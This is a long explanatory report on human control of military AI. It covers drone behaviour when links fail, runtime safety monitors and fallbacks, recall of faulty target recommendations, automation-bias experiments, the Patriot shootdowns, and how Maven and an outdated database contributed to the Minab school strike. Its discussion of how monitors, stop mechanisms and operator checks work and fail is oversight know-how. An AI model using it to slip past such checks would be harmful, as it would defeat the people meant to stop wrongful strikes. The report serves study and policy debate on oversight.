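|---|---|---|
| Stop, by landing, circling or diving into empty ground | A safe place is within reach | The vehicle comes down among civilians or in enemy hands |
| Return to base | It has fuel and can still navigate | The enemy has also jammed satellite navigation, or follows it home |
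| Continue the mission | The target is fixed and the approval is recent | The situation has changed and nobody can recall the vehicle |

Vehicles can combine these behaviours. A drone might circle for a while in case the link returns and then fly home, but it has to leave while it still has enough battery for the flight. If its battery will last 40 minutes, the flight home takes 25 and its operators want 5 in reserve, it can circle for at most 10 minutes.

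Continuing after the link fails is most dangerous when the system is a weapon. An operator may approve an attack on a truck on an empty road just before the link fails. A bus 900 metres away, travelling at 15 metres a second, would reach the truck in a minute and could get there before the weapon does. The force can make approvals expire, perhaps after 30 seconds for a moving target and much later for a bunker. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or consult an operator, so without a link it must end the engagement.

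Any rule a force sets for weapons that lose contact gives the enemy something to exploit. If the weapons always stop, a jammer becomes a cheap defence against all of them. If they always continue, jamming prevents the force from stopping a mistaken attack. Varying the behaviour by mission helps, because a camera drone can safely continue in many places where an armed one should turn back.

### Groups in which every vehicle obeys its limits

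A group of vehicles can do something its commander never intended even if each vehicle stays within its own limits. Suppose each of 20 drones may fire once every 10 minutes. If they all detect the same suspicious truck, they can fire 20 missiles at it without breaking a rule. Or suppose each drone must return to base when its battery falls to 30%. If they took off together, they may all leave at the same time, and the convoy they were protecting would be left without protection.

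A shared limit can prevent the first of these failures. A control station could issue three electronic permits for the whole group, and each drone would need one to fire. A drone that lost contact before receiving a permit could not fire, so a broken link could not raise the total above three. However, a permit held by a crashed drone would go unused. Counting the group's shots over the radio would be less safe, because a drone that had lost contact might not receive reports of the others' shots.

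Monitors can also conflict within a single aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. Near other aircraft, the same manoeuvre might cause a collision. A monitor that considers all the limits together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

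Human supervision becomes harder as groups of vehicles grow. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes a 2018 trial in which one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles using an experimental system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. One such vehicle usually needs about four people, so 17 might otherwise have needed 68. The system checked proposed plans against policies on airspace and conflicting routes. It also guided the operator through nine steps to engage a target and release a weapon.

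An operator who divides a minute equally among 17 vehicles can give each about 3.5 seconds. Suppose each vehicle needs help about once an hour, at random, and each problem takes a minute to solve. While the operator deals with one, there is nearly a one in four chance that another will need help. The second vehicle then has to wait, which adds to the reaction time its designers assumed. The study shows that one person can direct a large group when most of the vehicles behave, but managing 17 vehicles in a trial is different from stopping several at once.

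### Recalling recommendations that people have already used

Switching off decision-support software stops new recommendations but does not remove earlier ones from plans. After the software recommends a target, an analyst may copy the coordinates into a spreadsheet, a planner may assign an aircraft, and someone may put the target on a slide. Withdrawing the recommendation therefore also requires finding and correcting these records.

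A headquarters that discovers a fault can proceed as follows:

1. It disables the faulty model version everywhere, including on laptops and vehicles that are offline and will reconnect later.
2. It uses the decision logs to list every output of that version since the fault began.
3. It traces each output into the plans, messages and other software that used it.
4. It suspends any action that depends on these outputs and notifies the people responsible.
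5. Analysts review the cases again from the original evidence, starting with those closest to execution.

Suppose a model with a faulty update ran for ten days and produced 1,200 target recommendations.

| What had happened to them | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had opened them | 500 | Remove them and run a sound model on the same data |
| Analysts had rejected them | 200 | Check whether any rejected location remains in another database |
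| They were in plans for future strikes | 380 | Suspend the strikes and review the evidence |
| A force had already acted on them | 120 | Investigate for wrongful harm |

If a review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 380 planned strikes would take about 127 hours of work. If 100 of them are due within six hours, five analysts would need six hours and 40 minutes to review those. The suspension therefore has to take effect before the reviews begin, or some strikes will go ahead unchecked. The suspension is also a kind of false stop, since many of the targets may be valid, and delay can endanger troops who depend on the strikes.

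The list has to include more than target recommendations. If the software also reported that there was no hospital near a building, a planner may have relied on that report even though another source proposed the building as a target. If a second model used the faulty output as input, its recommendations are suspect too. Missed targets left no recommendation to trace, so someone must run the old data through a sound model to find them.

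Returning to the previous model version is quick but not always safe. If engineers retrained a detector to recognise newly camouflaged vehicles, the older version will miss them again. The force may have to work without the software until engineers correct the new version.

Every step in this procedure depends on records made before anyone knew of the fault. A shared identifier lets software find a recommendation in a database, but not on a printed map or in a sentence an officer retyped. Cancelling the boarding of the Chinese ship did not by itself correct the copies of the false report already in circulation.

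### Testing the stop

Simplex makes the fallback easier to test because testers do not have to wait for the network to make a dangerous mistake. They can replace the network with a program that deliberately flies toward the boundary and see whether the fallback takes over. They can also freeze a sensor reading, cut the radio link during a command or trigger two limits at once.

Testers should measure the longest delays as well as the average. In the border example, recovery fails if the delay exceeds 2 seconds. A monitor that normally takes 0.2 seconds, but takes 2.5 seconds once in every 1,000 checks, has a low average delay and will still occasionally let the drone cross the border. Tests of human intervention should use operators who are busy with other work, since someone waiting for a stop signal will react unusually quickly.

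A force can test its recall procedure with a drill. It places a harmless, secretly marked recommendation in the planning system, lets people copy it for a week and then orders its withdrawal. If staff find 47 of 50 copies within an hour, the force learns how fast the procedure works and that it missed three copies.

Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety authorities may require. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. Engineers therefore need mathematical proof for the monitor, switch and fallback, as well as tests to check whether the real aircraft behaves as the proof assumes.

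There appears to be no public tally of how often armed forces publish the results of such tests. Auto GCAS is unusually well documented, with public accounts of its design priorities, its 1.5-second criterion and its rescues. The Air Force published the number of intercepts in the X-62A's April 2026 flights, but not the delays, the false stops or the number of interventions by pilots or safety software. Armed forces can justify withholding the exact conditions that trigger a stop, because an enemy could exploit them. They have a weaker case for withholding the number of interventions per 100 flight hours, which would help outsiders judge whether the AI was flying safely or the safety system was repeatedly rescuing it.

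## What operators do with explanations, warnings and the power to refuse

A stop button or an approval step protects people only if operators use it when they should. Operators rely on a machine appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct ones.

The rate at which operators agree with the machine does not reveal either failure. Suppose three operators review the same 100 recommendations, 90 of which are right.

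| Operator | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Agreement with the machine | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| Checks carefully | 85 | 8 | 87% | 93 |
| Rejects almost at random | 78 | 1 | 87% | 79 |

The first operator always agrees with the machine, so every error passes. The other two have the same agreement rate, but the careful one lets two errors through and the random one nine. An operator can also be right to disagree often. Only 18% of the vehicle detector's alerts in the earlier example were right, so an analyst who judged every alert correctly would agree with just 18%.

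A new display or training course can change how willing operators are to accept outputs in general, or how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and a more persuasive display leads operators to accept 90% of the right ones instead of 80%, and 60% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. Correct decisions rise from 78 to 85, but operators also accept 6 wrong recommendations instead of 4. If the wrong recommendations they accept lead to strikes on civilians, the force is worse off with the new display even though overall accuracy has improved.

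### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military identification task. A journal published the study in 2024. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each of them completed ten trials:

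1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden.
2. In most trials, an adviser then recommended an answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right.
3. The participant kept or changed the first answer.

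Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

However, switching is not always a mistake, because it can also correct a wrong answer. A further analysis in the paper separates corrections from mistakes among people who had done badly in practice. When they switched, the share who moved from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This share is better evidence of appropriate reliance than the switching rate.

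To see whether soldiers would behave differently, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. The comparison used only the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

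| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These are percentages of all the analysed trials. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the cadets followed that advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable than they look, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper describes the analysed trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets completed 2,360 trials, of which 44% had AI advice and half were at the easier level. That gives about 519 easier trials with AI advice, nearly the same as the 516 analysed. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was right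 and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected right advice.

This problem would not undermine the finding about wrong advice. Wrong advice can mislead only a participant whose first answer was right. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they probably had more chances to be misled, yet they switched less often.

The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the civilians. Chance determined whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust. But a supplier's unsupported claim about testing might influence officers just as much.

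In both experiments the advice was right in only about half the trials, so neither shows how people treat a machine that is right 90% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. They also caution that they cannot prove training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the civilians and took the test three years later. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as with the five vehicles the detector missed.

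### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Experiments on explanations have mostly used civilians. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

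Other research suggests that an explanation is useful if it makes an answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made an error easy to spot. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the machine's answer when checking takes too much work.

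If this holds for analysts, an agent's three fluent paragraphs about why a warehouse is military may persuade them without helping them verify the claim. A link to the exact line of the patrol report would let them check in half a minute whether the report mentions army trucks. A heat map over a truck has the same weakness as the paragraphs unless the analyst knows what a wrong one would look like. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

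### Committing to a judgement first

People who have already written down an answer can compare it with the machine's, which may keep them from accepting the machine's answer automatically. Both aircraft experiments required a first answer in every trial, so they cannot measure the effect of requiring one, but two civilian studies can.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a nutrition task with AI help. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a military that chooses software by user ratings may reject the safer version.

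Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and reported that those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first made them more attached to their own answers but no better at recognising the AI's mistakes. Recording a provisional finding did not lengthen the task.

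The method is harder to apply to a detector that searches thousands of patches, because an analyst who receives a patch already knows that the software found something in it. A unit could mix alerts with an equal number of patches that raised none, and ask the analyst to label each one before seeing the software's label. That doubles the work, so it is better suited to objects someone has proposed as targets than to every alert. A ship's crew with 12 seconds to act cannot use the method.

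### The Patriot shootdowns

In the best-known military case of people acting on a machine's wrong classification, a US Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado jet described earlier, in March 2003.

According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the object an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

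They could check little else because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider view of the airspace. The missing reply was also weak evidence of an enemy missile, since the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If there are 1,000 friendly aircraft in an area for every enemy missile, and 2% of those aircraft do not answer, then 20 friendly aircraft fail to reply for every missile.

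The inquiry attributed the accident to several factors rather than to one careless operator. It blamed classification criteria that covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq might use, and training that focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. It also listed the firing rules, identification procedures and the battery's isolation as contributing factors. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

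On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), launchers had been on standby since the Tornado accident. An officer ordered them to "ready" as a precaution, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The people in charge had the authority to stop the launch but did not foresee that their order would cause it.

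Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, including an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found in 2005 that identification equipment had performed poorly, that batteries did not share enough information, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new displays, software and training.

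The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three wrong classifications. A crew could use the system for months without seeing an error, and so have no experience of recognising one.

The Tornado case is only partly an example of automation bias, because the crew had hardly any evidence against the classification. More scepticism would have helped only if it had led them to wait, and their training gave them no reason to think waiting was safe.

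### What the screen shows

A better display can give operators evidence they would otherwise lack. The Patriot screen showed one symbol, but it could have shown that the object met a broad rule for classifying missiles, had not answered an identification request and did not appear in any wider air picture because the data link was down. The same approach applies to four kinds of information about a possible target.

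| Information | Example on the screen | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "29% of alerts with this score were right in this area" | The area or the season has changed since the last check |
| Alternatives | "Military vehicle or tractor" | The right answer is something the model has no label for |
| Age of data | "Last seen in use by soldiers: four years ago" | A recent date may show only that someone edited the file |
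| Conflict between sources | "Camera: tank. Thermal sensor: no engine heat" | Two sources that agree may both rest on the same informant |

If the screen does not show how old the data is, an operator may assume the software would have flagged a stale record, as some people reportedly expected Maven to do.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score covers only part of the decision. Wood draws on research into how people use the word "trust" to separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A system might find enemy vehicles reliably without checking whether civilians are beside them. An officer who approves a strike because the software is usually right about vehicles has not yet considered the risk to civilians, which the law requires. A separate field for nearby civilians, with the time of the last observation, would at least show that the score does not account for them.

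Small design choices can also affect what operators decide. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a typed reason and a supervisor's signature, a tired operator has an incentive to approve. Designers can remove that incentive by requiring a short reason for both.

### Alarms, workload and fading skill

Operators who receive many false alarms learn to ignore real ones. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. The out-of-distribution monitor described earlier raised 575 alarms, of which 80 (14%) were real. If a crew responded to a random 14% of all the alarms, it would investigate about 11 of the 80 real problems and miss the other 69. It would do better to rank the alarms by severity and investigate the top 80, if many of the real ones ranked that high.

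A heavier workload leaves analysts less time to question each alert. At two minutes each, reviewing the detector's 244 alerts takes just over eight hours per mission. An analyst with only 40 minutes can spend about ten seconds on each. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often at the harder level.

Military software is often meant to let fewer people do more work. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that, with the Maven Smart System, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed 20 people to do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets stayed the same, each person would be responsible for 100 times as many. Software can take over the searching and copying that occupied most of the 2,000, but those people also had chances to notice that something was wrong.

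Skills may fade if people stop practising them, and Just Security warns that this de-skilling can erode independent judgement. The clearest recent figures come from a medical study published in 2025, in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

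Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions from software. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. A military force that lets software do routine identification may therefore end up without the experienced analysts best able to correct it, unless its analysts regularly work without the software.

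### Whether approval amounts to control

US officials say that people are in control because people make the final decision. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, KTVZ reported. In comments to Task & Purpose, a military news site, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly distinguished AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it.

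Critics reply that a person can make the final decision and still have little influence over it. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They apparently spoke at the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses at that hearing came from Amnesty International USA, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

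In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of rules for such software to a flawed presumption that it preserves human judgement because it only shapes the use of force. They argue that officers can hardly verify its recommendations independently when time is short. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that officers may treat a probability as a legal assessment, gradually lowering the standard of civilian protection.

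Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, offer a way to make the dispute more precise. They discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, and has too little time, understanding or power to change the outcome. A NATO team divided human control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

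- freedom to choose among the possible actions
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict its behaviour

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, so it had the first two dimensions. It had a minute to decide, but it did not know what was flying nearby or how broad the rule for classifying missiles was. Hegseth's statement concerns the first two dimensions and most of the criticism concerns the other four, so both can be right about the same strike.

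*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) goes further and claims that supervision by a person who can intervene "collapses under realistic operational conditions". The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The cadets seldom switched to wrong advice even under time pressure, though they were not in combat and their adviser had no record of success that might have made them complacent.

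The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee in May that Maven's engineers had built tools to "amplify human judgment". The testimony cited a fourfold increase in users, an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption and faster targeting in the war with Iran. These figures don't show whether officers exercised judgment, because they would be the same if officers approved everything.

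It is hard to establish from outside how operators used Lavender, an Israeli program that searched for suspected militants in Gaza. Just Security refers to reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as human decisions. Kahn and colleagues consider the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and attribute the outcomes to the confidence level that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision before operators saw any names.

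Two proposals to Congress would make human approval of targets more than a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked lawmakers in June to require that an operator approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgement. A bill covered in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The second rule is easier to audit, but its value depends on the source being independent. Suppose an outdated database leads the software to propose ten wrong targets. An officer who checks the same database would miss all ten errors, while a separate observer who wrongly confirms one in ten of those targets would miss only one.

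Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible, for instance when defences must fire within seconds. People can then control the system only by setting limits in advance, and someone has to think through the legal and moral contingencies when setting them.

### People also err without machines

Defenders of automation reply that critics compare it with an ideal human. In the nine-country study, participants identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, despite having no time limit and a clear view of the features. Even the human analysts who outperformed Maven's early models were wrong in 16% of cases.

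People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose combat system, they say, had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner. The readouts described earlier support only the narrower claim that the ship's computers had the right data, but the crew would still have done better to trust them.

A well-designed aid can reduce such errors. The automatic system that pulls F-16s out of dives has saved pilots who could not recover the aircraft themselves. For warnings and diagnoses, however, a poor aid can be worse than none. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and found that performance fell below the unaided level when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. Those studies were mostly laboratory simulations, so the figure can't be used as a battlefield threshold.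 But the finding does mean that anyone who claims a particular aid reduces errors has to compare people using it with the same people working without it.

### Measuring reliance in service

A force could collect three kinds of evidence about its operators while they work.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, is the easiest measure to calculate from decision logs, but it has to be reported with the machine's accuracy. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and operators reject only 3, they accept at least 7 wrong ones. A higher rate does not show that operators are catching the errors, because they may be rejecting correct recommendations, as the first table showed. A sudden fall in the rate after a staff cut or a software update is a good reason to investigate.

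A very short review time can show that a check did not happen, as with the analyst in the earlier log who accepted an alert after four seconds. A longer time does not prove that an officer checked the alert, since they may have been on the phone. If a unit sets a minimum time, people will learn to wait before they click. Logging which sources the officer opened gives stronger evidence of a check.

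Planting errors is a direct way to test how much operators rely on a system's recommendations. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could likewise insert recommendations it knows are wrong, such as ones that label a tractor as a tank or a clinic as the military site it used to be. Software would have to block these recommendations from reaching any weapon or plan, even if everyone approved them, and remove every copy afterwards.

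Suppose a unit handles 2,000 recommendations a month and 20 of them are planted errors. If operators catch 15, the estimated detection rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Several months of results would narrow the range. The unit should also plant correct recommendations that look unusual, because otherwise operators who reject everything odd would get a perfect score. To measure errors of omission, it can add images of known vehicles that the detector missed and see whether operators find them without an alert.

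Operators who know that some errors are planted to test them may become more careful, which is partly the purpose. But if planted errors are much more common than real ones, the results will overstate how alert operators are when the machine has been right for weeks. A unit can reduce this problem by keeping planted errors rare and irregular, and by testing at the end of a night shift as well as in the middle of the morning.

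## The Minab school strike: what was recorded, what was seen and what could be stopped

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during school hours on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US databases still listed it as a military site.

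A UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts published its conclusions about the strike in September 2026. The US military ran its own investigation but had not published it by then, so most of what outsiders know about the American decision chain comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. Bloomberg's account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon review, is the most detailed. Torpey (2026) summarised it for the technology site Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

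### The strike and the number of dead

The UN mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), which quotes the mission's report and was published by YAC News, a small campaigning news site. That conclusion rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. The mission found that one missile hit the lower floor and a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Just Security gives a different sequence, in which the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room and the second of three missiles hit that room.

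Weapons specialists identified the missiles as Tomahawks, an American cruise missile. President Trump initially blamed Iran, which is not known to have any, as Anzalone (2026) notes in *UN Report*.

The casualty counts come partly from Iranian officials, whose figures Reuters (2026), Air Force Times and Human Rights Watch relayed, and partly from outside investigators such as Amnesty International.

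| Who gave the count | Number killed |
|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador, in Reuters on 11 March | 150 students |
| Iranian officials in Geneva, in Reuters on 17 March | 168 children |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Air Force Times | At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Iranian authorities, in a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 people |
| Amnesty International | 156 people, including over 120 children |
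| UN mission, in YAC News | At least 156 people, mostly children |

One report gives 168 as the number of children killed and another gives it as the total killed, so one of them may have mislabelled the figure. Amnesty International and the UN mission both give about 156. Torpey gives at least 123 children, and the UN's news service, in *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026), gives about 120.

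### How Maven works and what it was used for

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them and work out what a strike needs, from fuel to munitions. Language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. Work that once took hours or days can take minutes.

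Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The Minab compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance. Former military officials told Albergotti that such a site would have come from a list the US had compiled over decades. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers review it. The officials said the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Maven's early difficulty recognising tanks therefore has little bearing on this strike, and no published account claims that an image detector mistook the school for something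 else.

Reports conflict on whether a language model helped choose the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. Bloomberg's sources say only that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that Maven returned it as a recommended first-day target. The recommendation could have come from a simple sorting rule, a trained model or a language model, and each would need a different kind of explanation.

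### A true note in the wrong database

Satellite images had shown for years that the building was no longer part of the base. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Torpey, the walls and separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

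An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database that US forces use to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees that database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the MIDB.

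The note could have reached the planners only if someone had copied it into MIDB by hand or a program had searched both systems, and apparently neither happened. Officers at Central Command then created the target coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data, according to the New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites. Both systems may have worked as designed. One stored the analyst's note and the other returned the entry it held, and only someone who looked at both would have seen the contradiction.

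The published accounts do not quote the note. If it mentioned new walls but not a school, a planner who found it would have had reason to order fresh images, but not yet to remove the target.

Old imagery may also have contributed to the mistake, but its age cannot fully explain it. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall was up and the playground markings had appeared in at least one commercial image. Both would therefore have been visible to whoever examined the imagery, unless it was too coarse or an even older image was used. The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

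The weakness was well known. In the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems with the database system. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

### What users expected Maven to catch

Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. Torpey adds that it is unclear why they expected this.

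If the software does not make such checks, the absence of a warning is not evidence about the record either way. But a user who believes the software does make them will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record passed. Adding a line that read "Age of record: not checked" would have removed the ambiguity with almost no effort.

Nobody outside the investigation knows what the screen showed for Minab. If it displayed the date of the last image and officers ignored it, the main failure was in their training or workload. If they had to click three times to find the date, the display's design was also at fault. A log of the operator's screen, with the time of each action, would show which of these happened.

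The experiments on automation bias described in the previous section gave participants advice that contradicted their own first answer. A planner looking at the Minab file may have had no contradictory evidence, because the military label was in the authoritative database and the software based its recommendation on that label. In that case, following the recommendation was a failure to look for more evidence, which is harder to notice than ignoring evidence on the screen.

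### Why 86 seconds is not the review time

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for additional confirmations.

That figure would be the review time only if one person had checked the targets one at a time, starting when the war began. If 50 people had worked in parallel throughout the 24 hours, they could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Reviews of deliberate targets also begin long before a war. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The school was hit on the first morning, so most of its review must have taken place before the 24-hour count started.

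The number of targets still matters, because a force that wants 1,000 ready for the first day has to check them all beforehand. The check on the Minab target could have taken several hours or a few seconds. Only the review records could show which, and they are not public.

### The checks that could have stopped it

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for Minab.

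Vetting would have helped only if the reviewers had checked the target against a source other than MIDB. The label "naval facility" came from MIDB, so a lawyer or intelligence officer who checked the file against that database would have found that the two matched. A recent photograph or a web search could have contradicted the label.

Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could also have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images for changes. Albergotti's sources said this was common practice but did not know whether anyone had requested it in this case. This arrangement left a gap because the software, which was better at spotting changes, was used only after a person became suspicious.

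Civilian-harm specialists might have provided another check. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. But Bloomberg's sources said that staffing on such teams across the Pentagon had fallen by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. At 20 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and a team of ten about 33 hours each.

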